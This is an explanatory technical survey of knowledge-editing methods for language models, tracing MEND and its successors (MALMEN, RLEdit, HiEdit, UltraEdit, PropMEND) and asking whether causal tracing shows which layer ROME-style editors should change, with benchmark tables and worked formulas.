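Before training MEND, the user chooses which matrices it may change. Every edit then changes all of them, without searching for where the fact is stored. In GPT-style models and BERT, Mitchell and colleagues chose the MLP matrices of the last three layers. In BART and T5, they chose those of the last two layers of both the encoder and the decoder.

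In GPT-J, these are the last 3 of 28 layers, far from the middle layers, where the effects of the subject's last token in causal tracing were strongest. The last layer's MLP cannot affect the answer through the subject's tokens, because no later attention block can move information from them to the end of the prompt. As Katz and colleagues show, the last layer's gradient for a one-token answer therefore has rank one and comes entirely from the final token. An edit there can make the model write "Paris" at the end of the prompt, regardless of what earlier layers retrieved about the Space Needle.

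A successful MEND edit is therefore no evidence that the edited layers stored the fact. For ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by contrast, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose the layer. Some successors of MEND also choose layers differently. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a second network to select half of the available layers for each edit. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that lower layers work better when the model has to reason from the new fact.

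Mitchell and colleagues also tested MEND on attention matrices instead of the MLP matrices in the same layers. This lowered edit success (a combined score for reliability and generality) in all four models, from 0.88 to 0.54 in GPT-J and from 0.89 to 0.78 in T5-XXL. They note that this may simply be because MLP matrices hold most of the parameters. KnowledgeEditor, which could change both kinds of matrix in every layer, made its largest changes to the attention matrices that produce queries and keys. The models and tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that the matrices a learned editor relies on depend partly on the editor's design, which makes them a poor guide to where facts are stored.

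### The 2021 results

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on some of the largest models publicly available in 2021. The T5 models answered questions from zsRE and rephrasings made by translating each question into another language and back.

The dataset for the GPT-style models contains about 68,000 edits made from Wikipedia passages. In each edit, the model had to continue a passage with ten particular tokens generated by a smaller model, distilGPT-2. A shortened version of the passage served as the rephrasing. These edits test whether MEND can impose a given continuation, which need not contain a fact.

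"Fast Model Editing at Scale" compares MEND with KnowledgeEditor and two forms of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning ran until the model gave the new answer, for at most 100 steps. The other form also used the locality loss, which required access to the training data during editing. The table gives edit success, the share of correct answers on the edited prompt and its rephrasings. For the GPT models, the brackets show how much the edit increased perplexity on other text, where higher perplexity means worse predictions.

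| Method | GPT-Neo (2.7B) | GPT-J (6B) | T5-XL (2.8B) | T5-XXL (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 (0.195) | 0.80 (0.125) | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with locality loss | 0.40 (0.026) | 0.36 (0.109) | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.00 (0.137) | 0.01 (0.068) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.81 (0.057) | 0.88 (0.031) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

MEND had the highest edit success in every model, but in T5-XXL it beat plain fine-tuning by only two points. For the T5 models, no method lowered accuracy on other questions by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This does not show that the edits left other answers unchanged, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. T5-small, which Mitchell and colleagues used for illustration, answered only about a quarter of such questions correctly, so an edit could have changed most of its answers without lowering its accuracy.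 They also suggest that the T5 models may not have finished learning the task, in which case an edit also acts as extra training, which hides some of the damage.

KnowledgeEditor's collapse is harder to explain. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that its mask and offset, which have rank one however long the answer is, are too limited for the ten-token continuations. But the masked gradient can still have as high a rank as the original. Their explanation also doesn't account for the T5 results, since KnowledgeEditor scored 0.98 on zsRE with the much smaller BART-base. Part of the reason may be that Mitchell and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the rate De Cao and colleagues used.

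On small models, where ENN could run too, MEND had less of an advantage:

| Method | BERT-base, fact-checking | BART-base, zsRE | distilGPT-2, continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.29 (0.938) |
| Fine-tuning with locality loss | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.17 (0.059) |
| ENN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 (0.094) |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 (0.595) |
| MEND | > 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 (0.225) |

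On the continuations, ENN had higher edit success than MEND and less than half the increase in perplexity. On zsRE, even plain fine-tuning reached an edit success of 0.96.

Another comparison shows that the zsRE test was easy, because recognising a reworded question was enough to pass it. Mitchell and colleagues built a cache that leaves the weights unchanged. It stores the new answer with the average of the edited question's final-layer vectors, and returns that answer whenever a later question has a similar average. On zsRE with BART-base, the cache scored above 0.99 and lowered accuracy on other questions by 0.002, the same as MEND. It did much worse than MEND on a harder version of zsRE (0.32 compared with 0.66) and failed completely on the continuations. It was also sensitive to the similarity threshold, and doubling it on zsRE lowered accuracy on other questions by 0.22.

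Mitchell and colleagues also tested which parts of MEND mattered. Without the normalisation, or with random values in place of the zeros in *U*₁ and *U*₂, edits became noticeably less effective and training took roughly ten times as long. Sharing editors between layers made little difference. A reduced version that transforms only the shorter of the two vectors *u* and δ still produced effective edits. In larger models, this would make the editor considerably smaller.

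Edits to T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, show two ways MEND can fail. MEND corrected the model's answer for the maker of the Astra from Mahindra to Opel. The edited model still attributed the Mustang to Ford and the Wrangler to Jeep, but it now gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. An edit about the designer of the Burj Khalifa did not spread far enough. It carried over to the question "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not to the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?" Mitchell and colleagues suggest that harder locality examples in training might help with the first kind of error, which includes the one about Mexico's vice president.

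To make several edits at once, MEND computes each one separately and adds up the weight changes. For 25 simultaneous edits to BART-base, the paper's table gives an edit success of 0.89 and an accuracy loss of 1.1 percentage points, but its text gives 96% and less than one point. Mazzia and colleagues point out that performance drops considerably with more than 100 simultaneous edits. MEND designs each weight change for the original model, and when the changes are added together, one edit can cancel part of another.

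## How well edits by MEND and its successors hold

A useful edit has to leave closely related facts unchanged, survive later edits, and affect questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Mitchell and colleagues tested little of this in their 2021 experiments. They mostly made single edits, used simple rewordings to check whether an edit generalized, and used random questions to check whether it affected other facts.

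### Facts about neighbouring subjects

Meng and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records, making one edit per record. The tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the new, false object and the true one, neither of which has to be its top answer. An edit counts as successful if the false object is then more probable than the true one, and the same test applies to rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, the true object must remain more probable.

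The comparison used two versions each of MEND and KnowledgeEditor, one trained on the Wikipedia continuation task and the other on 10,000 CounterFact records with the default settings. ROME, which calculates a change to a single MLP matrix, needs no training on example edits. The first three columns of scores give the percentage of prompts that passed. The last column gives how much more probable the true object was than the false one on neighbouring subjects, on average, in percentage points.

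| Editor | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Neighbours | Lead of true object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | −69.9 |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | −63.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 |

Training on CounterFact almost solved the problem of rewordings, but edits then also changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. The edited model favoured the false object over the true one by 65.6 points on rewordings of the edited fact and by 69.9 points on neighbouring subjects, so it hardly distinguished between them. After the edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow, such a model would be about as likely to place the Turkish Red Crescent there as the university.

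The version of MEND trained on Wikipedia text didn't apply edits consistently to their subject, and it also changed facts about other subjects. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL still described him as working with the physicist Henri Becquerel, and it gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. MEND did somewhat better on GPT-J in a test of 2,000 records. It scored 97.4 on the edited prompts, 53.6 on rewordings and 53.9 on prompts about neighbouring subjects, while ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9.

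MEND looks very good on zsRE. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with 10,000 records, again one at a time, and counted how often the model's top answer was correct. The version of MEND they trained on zsRE scored 99.4% on the edited questions and 99.3% on rewordings, beating ROME on the rewordings. Without that training, MEND scored 75.9% and 65.3%. Accuracy on random, unrelated questions was 24.1% with either version and 24.2% in the unedited model.

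MEND's training losses allow this combination of results because Mitchell and colleagues sample the inputs for the locality loss independently of the edit. Suppose one in 1,000 of these inputs concerns a neighbour, and ruining a neighbour's answer adds 5 units of KL divergence. An editor that ruins every neighbour's answer then raises its average locality loss by only 0.005. If this also raises the new answer's probability on rewordings from 0.80 to 0.97, the edit loss falls by 0.193. MEND multiplies the edit loss by 0.1, so its contribution to the total loss falls by 0.019, nearly four times the increase in locality loss.

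These numbers are invented, but KnowledgeEditor's results support the explanation. KnowledgeEditor has a different architecture from MEND but a similar training objective. Training it on CounterFact raised its score on rewordings from 75.4 to 95.8 but lowered its score on neighbours from 30.9 to 6.9. The CounterFact results are therefore evidence against MEND as Mitchell and colleagues trained it, but they don't show how well the same network would do if it were trained with neighbours as locality examples.

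### Thousands of edits at once

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers. They compared it with MEND by making 10,000 edits to GPT-J before testing any. For MEND, they accumulated the gradients of all the edits and used the editor from the earlier ROME study. The zsRE columns again count correct top answers, and the CounterFact columns compare the probabilities of two objects.

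| Editor | zsRE, edited | zsRE, reworded | zsRE, random | CounterFact, edited | CounterFact, reworded | CounterFact, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

On zsRE, the model answered fewer of the 10,000 questions correctly after MEND's edits than before. On CounterFact, MEND changed almost nothing, which also explains its high score on neighbours. In tests with increasing numbers of CounterFact edits, MEND did well with one edit, but its performance was falling rapidly at six, and it had lost all effect before 1,000. MEND's one advantage was speed, since it made the 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, compared with about seven and a half hours for MEMIT.

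Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, blame cancellation between the weight changes that MEND adds together. This can't be the whole explanation for the CounterFact result, because the sum of 10,000 equally large changes in unrelated directions would still be about 100 times as large as one of them, which should have disturbed the model noticeably. Tan and colleagues also note that earlier comparisons used a version of MEND that had not been trained for large numbers of edits.

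Their own method, MALMEN (Massive Language Model Editing Network), keeps MEND's editor network but replaces the addition. For each token *j*, the editor proposes a weight change *S*ⱼ. Applied to that token's input *u*ⱼ, this would change the layer's output by

*d*ⱼ = *S*ⱼ*u*ⱼ

MALMEN then looks for a single weight change *S* that comes as close as possible to producing all these output changes. It minimises

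Σⱼ ‖*Su*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ‖² + λ‖*S*‖²

where λ controls the penalty on large weight changes. If *U* is the matrix whose columns are the inputs and *D* the matrix whose columns are the desired output changes, the solution is

*S* = *DU*ᵀ(*UU*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and one edit should raise the output by 1 for the input (1, 2) while another should lower it by 1 for the input (2, 1). The weight changes (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.2) would each do this alone. Their sum, (−0.2, 0.2), raises the first output and lowers the second by only 0.2 each, so the edits cancel 80% of each other's effect. With λ = 0, MALMEN's formula gives (−1, 1), which produces both changes exactly.

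That solution is five times as long as the sum, so it could do more damage elsewhere. Raising λ to 1 halves the solution to (−0.5, 0.5), and each edit then has half its intended effect. MALMEN learns a value of λ for each layer. When there are more independent inputs than the layer has dimensions, generally no single weight change can satisfy every edit, so the formula gives a compromise.

MEMIT solves a similar least-squares problem, but it also includes an estimate of the inputs the layer receives on ordinary text, so that the solution changes the layer's outputs for those inputs as little as possible. MALMEN's formula includes only the inputs from the edits, so it relies on the trained editor to produce changes that leave other answers alone. This again makes the choice of locality examples important.

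Training an editor on thousands of simultaneous edits would normally take too much memory, because backpropagation has to store the editor's intermediate results for every token. To avoid this, MALMEN first backpropagates the loss through the language model to the edited weight matrices, whose gradient is the same size however many edits there are. It then calculates the gradient for each *d*ⱼ from the formula and passes the tokens through the editor in batches.

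Tan and colleagues used MALMEN to make as many as 16,384 edits at once to GPT-J and T5-XL. They report that it can edit hundreds of times more facts than MEND with the same editor architecture, and that it outperforms MEMIT. They tested it on fact-checking and question answering, and measured success by the model's top answer.

### A model that keeps changing

Making all corrections in one batch is often impractical, because new errors turn up after the first batch is in place. An editor trained on the original weights then has to edit a model it has already changed. The editor takes activations and output errors as inputs, and both shift as the weights change.

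MEND normalises *u* using the mean and standard deviation from its practice edits, which can go wrong once earlier edits have changed the typical values of *u*. For example, if one entry averaged 2 in practice with a standard deviation of 0.5, and earlier edits have moved its typical value to 4, the normalised value is (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4, far outside the range on which the editor learned. MEND's training also never rewards it for protecting earlier edits, since each practice edit is discarded before the next begins.

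Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, address both problems with RLEdit, which trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. After each practice edit, the changed weights stay in place, and the editor receives its next gradient from the changed model. The loss at each step has three parts:

- the edit loss and locality loss for the current fact, with the original model as the reference for locality
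- the same losses for the last few facts, with less weight on older ones
- a penalty on the squared size of the weight change

The editor's parameters change only after the whole sequence, based on the total loss. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the weight change as the action and the negative loss as the reward. But their algorithm backpropagates the losses directly into the editor, so in practice it is close to MEND's training extended over many steps.

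In a test of RLEdit, 8,000 facts were edited in 400 successive batches of 20, and all were measured after the last batch. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, RLEdit scored 89.42 on the edited questions, 87.32 on rewordings and 44.78 on unrelated questions. MEND scored zero on all three, and MALMEN scored 9.87, 9.00 and 2.11. With Mistral-7B, RLEdit scored 71.12 on the edited questions, while MEND and MALMEN both scored zero.

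RLEdit's advantage over MALMEN depends on the model and dataset. With Gemma-2-9B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, RLEdit scored 95.44 on edited claims and MALMEN scored 94.56. Their scores on rewordings and unrelated claims were also within a point of each other. But with Llama-3-8B, MALMEN scored 0.01 on edited FEVER claims.

Li and colleagues addressed the problem of outdated inputs by retraining the editor before each batch, but most scores stayed low. On zsRE, MEND still scored zero with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and only 8.84 with Gemma-2-9B. Retraining raised MALMEN's score from 9.87 to 12.23 with Llama-3-8B and from 46.60 to 56.97 with Gemma-2-9B. These results suggest that protecting earlier edits matters at least as much as keeping the editor up to date. But the retraining must have been brief, because retrained MEND took an average of 5.9 seconds per fact, or about two minutes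 per batch of 20, whereas Mitchell and colleagues allowed up to a day for training.

Applying RLEdit's training to the older editors also improved their average scores, by 22.89% for MEND and 51.86% for MALMEN, in a smaller test with 20 batches of 100 facts.

### Choosing layers for each edit

HiEdit, by Wang and colleagues, builds on RLEdit and changes only half of the available layers in each edit. A selector network takes the vectors *u* and δ from every candidate layer as input and scores each layer, and the editor changes those with the highest scores. To train the selector, Wang and colleagues compare the loss after editing the selected layers with the loss after editing all the candidate layers, and reward the selector for the difference.

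In their main test, they made 8,000 edits one at a time, so the weights changed 8,000 times in succession, compared with 400 times in Li and colleagues' test. The table shows how often the model correctly answered edited zsRE questions in each test. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, calculates its weight changes directly.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, 400 × 20 | Llama-3-8B, 8,000 × 1 | Gemma-2-9B, 400 × 20 | Gemma-2-9B, 8,000 × 1 |
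|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.78 |
| MALMEN | 9.87 | 5.09 | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.83 | 16.22 | 81.18 | 15.79 |
| RLEdit | 89.42 | 81.43 | 84.37 | 69.11 |
| HiEdit | – | 82.10 | – | 82.12 |

AlphaEdit's score with Llama-3-8B falls from 86.83 to 16.22 between the two tests, even though both use the same number of facts, dataset and models. Batching is the most visible difference, but implementation details may also have contributed. MEND's score of 20.78 with Gemma-2-9B is also poor, because the unedited model already answered 32.75% of these questions correctly.

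HiEdit's lead over RLEdit is large for Gemma-2-9B and under one point for Llama-3-8B. With Llama-3-8B, HiEdit had a larger lead on unrelated questions, where its accuracy was 48.42%, compared with 42.73% for RLEdit. It also retained early edits better. After all 8,000 edits, the average score for the first facts in the sequence, measured on the original questions and their rewordings, was 75.16 with HiEdit and 70.72 with RLEdit.

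However, the unedited Llama-3-8B answered only 38.64% of the unrelated questions correctly, almost ten points lower than after editing. The score therefore can't measure only how well editing preserves what the model knew. Thousands of zsRE edits probably also train the model to answer questions in the dataset's style, which can hide damage to individual facts.

To check whether the choice of layers matters, Wang and colleagues also selected layers at random. The two random versions did about as well on the edited questions, scoring 81.00 and 80.12, but their accuracy on unrelated questions was only 30.32% and 33.60%. The selector therefore finds layers where an edit does less damage, but these are not necessarily the layers where the model stores the fact. It chose layer 13 for more than 88% of 2,000 facts, so much of its choice was the same whatever the fact.

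On CounterFact, the result depends heavily on how one scores an answer. With Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues first compared the probabilities of the false and the true object, then used a stricter test that requires the right tokens to be the model's top choice:

| Editor | Edited prompt, comparison | Edited prompt, top choice | Neighbours, comparison | Neighbours, top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
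| None | 7.20 | 1.01 | 89.77 | 21.74 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.24 | 0.29 | 44.03 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.06 | 11.64 | 48.54 | 1.49 |
| RLEdit | 66.35 | 27.93 | 44.79 | 10.83 |
| HiEdit | 66.53 | 31.66 | 45.70 | 10.80 |

Plain fine-tuning scores almost as well as HiEdit on the first measure, and AlphaEdit scores better than both, but on the second measure the fine-tuned model almost never gives the new answer. Scores near 50 on the first measure may mean very little, because a badly damaged model can still rank one object above the other about half the time. HiEdit is the best editor on the edited prompts by the second, stricter measure, but it gets fewer than a third of them right, and its accuracy on neighbours is half that of the unedited model.

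Wang and colleagues also made 20,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B and tracked its performance on six general language tasks. After 10,000 edits with HiEdit, the model's results on most tasks were still comparable to the unedited model's. With most other methods, performance declined sharply after 5,000 edits.

### Doing without a trained editor

RLEdit's success raises the question of how much the learned transformation of the gradient contributes. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained editor with fixed formulas. These take the same kind of input as MEND, a layer's activation *h* and output gradient *g* at the position of the answer.

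UltraEdit first normalises both vectors, using averages and standard deviations that it updates with every batch of edits. In the earlier example, where an entry's typical value drifted from 2 to 4, the running average would move upwards too, so the normalised values would stay closer to their usual range. If *h̃* and *g̃* are the normalised vectors, the desired change to the layer's output is

*v* = −η‖*h̃*‖²*g̃*

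where η is a step size. This is the output change that a plain gradient step would produce if the layer's input and error were *h̃* and *g̃*. The step would change the weights by −η*g̃h̃*ᵀ, and multiplying this matrix by *h̃* gives *v*. UltraEdit then solves a least-squares problem like MALMEN's to find one weight change for the whole batch, with the penalty λ fixed at 1. It is therefore close to a version of MALMEN in which normalisation has replaced the editor network.

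Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit made up to two million edits with high accuracy on a question-answering benchmark they built from Wikidata. They also compared methods on 20,000 zsRE edits across GPT-J, Mistral and Llama-3. UltraEdit was more than seven times as fast as the previous best method and used less than a quarter of the graphics memory, so it could edit a seven-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer card.

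These results suggest that stable normalisation and the least-squares step can replace much of what earlier methods trained an editor to do. But the study's five datasets do not include CounterFact, so high accuracy after two million edits is little evidence that UltraEdit avoids MEND's problem with neighbouring subjects, especially as UltraEdit has no locality loss.

### Questions that follow from the fact

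If an edit makes Keir Starmer the British prime minister, the edited model should also give 1962 as the year the prime minister was born. MEND's training gives it no reason to achieve this, because its edit loss covers only rewordings. In PropMEND, Liu and colleagues replace the rewordings with questions that follow from the new fact:

edit loss = average of −log P(answer) over the follow-up questions

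The editor still receives only the gradient for the fact itself and has to turn it into a weight change that lets the model combine the new fact with facts it already stores, such as Starmer's year of birth. Liu and colleagues also compute the gradient over the fact's whole text, whereas MEND uses only the answer tokens, and they edit lower layers than MEND does.

Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdit, a dataset of edits with follow-up questions, using 500 single edits to a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had tuned to give short answers. They used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether the answers were correct. They separated questions whose answer appears in the edit's text from those whose answer doesn't, because a model can get the first kind right by repeating part of the new fact.

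| Method | Answer in the edit's text | Answer not in the edit's text |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| MEMIT | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 |
| Fact placed in the prompt, no edit | 36.7 | 22.4 |

MEND and fine-tuning taught the model to repeat the new fact but left it slightly worse at questions that required reasoning from it. PropMEND scored 22.4 on those questions, the same as the unedited model with the fact in its prompt. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the new facts, because PropMEND also raised the score from 27.7 to 35.4 on questions whose answers should stay the same and don't appear in the edit's text. It seems to have made the model better at the dataset's questions in general.

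Another drawback of RippleEdit is that many questions concern obscure people and places. If the model doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are, no edit about the prime minister can help it name them. Liu and colleagues therefore built Controlled RippleEdit, in which each edit introduces an invented person or company with links to three well-known entities. For example, one edit includes the fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model must then name the currency of the country where he was born.

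Liu and colleagues trained the editor on 4,000 such edits and tested it on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, again with single edits and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Besides ordinary test cases, they used entities, relations (properties such as a country's currency) or both that were missing from the editor's training. The language model itself had generally learned the entities and relations, and they had given it some extra training on them.

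| Method | Familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| MEND | 12.3 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| MEMIT | 16.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |
| Fact placed in the prompt, no edit | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |

On familiar entities and relations, PropMEND does as well as putting the new fact in the prompt. Its score drops by almost half when either the entities or the relations are new, and to 17.7 when both are, whereas prompting still scores 51.9. The model can therefore answer many of these questions when it reads the new fact, but PropMEND's weight change doesn't enable it to. This suggests that the editor has partly learned to connect facts to particular entities and relations, and has only partly learned a general way to make a fact usable.

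Most of PropMEND's gain on familiar cases comes from training on follow-up questions. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing those questions with rewordings lowered the score from 56.7 to 10.6. Moving the edits to the top five layers lowered it to 41.2, and taking the gradient only over answer tokens lowered it to 42.5.

Liu and colleagues also enlarged the editor from 163 million to 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice the size of the model it edits, and trained it on a larger set of 30,000 edits. The score rose to 98.5 on familiar cases, 42.2 on new entities and 42.9 on new relations, but hardly changed, at 17.8, when both the entities and the relations were new. Training on a wider range of relations might help more than adding examples of the same ones.

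PropMEND's tests all made one edit at a time, so they don't show whether a model edited with PropMEND would still answer follow-up questions correctly after thousands of later edits, which Li and colleagues designed RLEdit to handle.

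## Does locating a fact tell us where to edit it?

Mitchell and colleagues chose MEND's layers by hand, and Wang and colleagues trained a network to choose HiEdit's. Causal tracing seems to offer a more principled choice, based on three premises:

1. Causal tracing finds the layer whose activations carry the fact.
2. The weights of that layer store the fact.
3. The best way to change a fact is to change the weights that store it.

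If all three are true, an editor should change the layer that tracing finds. Researchers still choose layers this way. For example, *Moir* (2026) traces 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models, then uses MEMIT to edit the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. The argument became influential through ROME, which changes only one layer, so choosing the wrong layer would matter more for ROME than for an editor that changes many.

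### How ROME rewrites a layer

ROME changes *W*, the second matrix of one MLP block, and treats it as a key-value store. To move the Space Needle to Paris, Meng and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. **Find the key.** They place short random texts before the name "Space Needle", record the neuron activations at its last token and average them over 50 such texts. The result is the key *k*\*.
2. **Find the value.** They treat the block's output at that token as a free vector and adjust it by gradient descent until the model answers "Paris". A second loss term keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing. The result is the value *v*\*.
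3. **Change the weights.** They solve for the matrix that maps *k*\* exactly to *v*\* and otherwise disturbs the layer's outputs as little as possible.

The solution to the third step is

new *W* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

where *C* is the sum of *kk*ᵀ over the keys of ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

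Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, the key is (1, 1), and the output should rise by 1. Ordinary text activates the first neuron more, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A change in the direction of the plain gradient would add (0.5, 0.5) to the weights, whereas ROME adds (0.2, 0.8). With ROME, the output for a prompt with the key (2, 0) rises by 0.4 instead of 1.0. The output for a prompt with the key (0, 1) rises by 0.8 instead of 0.5, but such prompts are rarer. The total squared disturbance over ordinary text is 0.8 with ROME and 1.25 with the plain gradient.

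MEND learns from practice edits which vector should replace the layer's input in the update, whereas ROME calculates that vector as *C*⁻¹*k*\*. ROME also uses gradients differently, following the gradient with respect to an activation, the block's output, and then working out the weights.

None of the three steps checks whether the chosen layer stored the old fact. The second step searches for any output at that layer that makes the later layers answer "Paris".

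### Averages over many facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, where generality and locality both peaked in the middle layers. Generality was highest at layer 18. In causal tracing, restoring the running vector had its largest average effect nearby, at layer 15. They took these results as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

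But the two curves could peak in similar places for another reason. By a middle layer, the model has already combined the tokens of the name, and later attention blocks can still carry new information to the end of the prompt. That would make the layer a good place to edit, regardless of where the old fact came from.

A curve averaged over all facts hides the differences between them, so a better test is to compare facts with one another. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work better at layer 6 for facts that trace to layer 6 than for facts that trace to layer 18.

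### One fact, three traced layers

Even for a single fact, tracing may not give a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, reports traces for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower:

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

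The last two prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". In a model that reads from left to right, later words can't affect earlier activations, so the weights compute exactly the same thing at the tower's tokens in both prompts. Yet the traced layer moves from 16 to 20. The difference must come from how the model uses that information later in the prompt, or from the random noise in the trace.

Three prompts are only an illustration, and *KnowledgeDebugger* notes that the traces tended to fall in a similar region of the model. A trace may therefore be stable enough for choosing a region, but not for choosing a single layer.

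### Comparing facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared facts with one another, using 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but many of the facts traced to other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

They edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success by the rewrite score:

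rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. The tracing effect at a layer is measured by restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at one token at a time. It is the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability lost to noise.

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

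Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict the rewrite score across all layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.947), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. If we already know which layer ROME will edit, adding the tracing effect barely improves our prediction of how well the edit will work.

### Could near-perfect success hide a relation?

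ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. The high R² for the choice of layer therefore probably comes mostly from ROME's poor results at layer 28. Because nearly all scores at the other layers were high, there was little variation for tracing to predict.

However, Hase and colleagues found much the same with editors and measures for which the choice of layer left more variation to explain. When they fine-tuned a single layer with a limit on the weight changes, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation in rewrite scores, and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. For ROME's success on reworded prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9%, and tracing added 2.4 points. For its effect on neighbouring subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 0.5 points.

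The 2.4-point gain for rewordings is small, and it doesn't show that edits generalised better where the trace was stronger. The regression fits a separate slope for each layer, so the relation could be positive at some layers and negative at others. With the choice of layer left out of the regression, tracing explained only 0.1% of the variation.

Most facts might be spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of the fact, so Hase and colleagues also looked separately at 74 facts with concentrated traces. For each of these facts, at most three other layers had at least half of the peak effect. Tracing added only 0.2 points for this group. The conclusion also held on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, with ten-layer windows, with effects measured only at the subject's last token, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero.

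Their appendix raises a separate problem for the idea of a best layer. After each edit, they checked how well the model still predicted its own earlier descriptions of the subject. Edits to later layers generally did less damage on this measure, while edits to earlier layers mostly scored better on the others. When they averaged all the measures, the differences between layers shrank and the best results shifted slightly towards the middle layers.

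### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

ROME inserts a false answer, whereas causal tracing restores a true one. Hase and colleagues tested whether this mismatch explained their result by repeating the analysis with four other tasks, each closer to tracing in some way. In their example, the model completes the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain".

The four editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows how much of the variation the choice of layer explained, as a range across the four methods, and the most that tracing added for any of them.

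| Task | Goal in the example | Explained by layer | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the noisy run likely | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
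| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely despite noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

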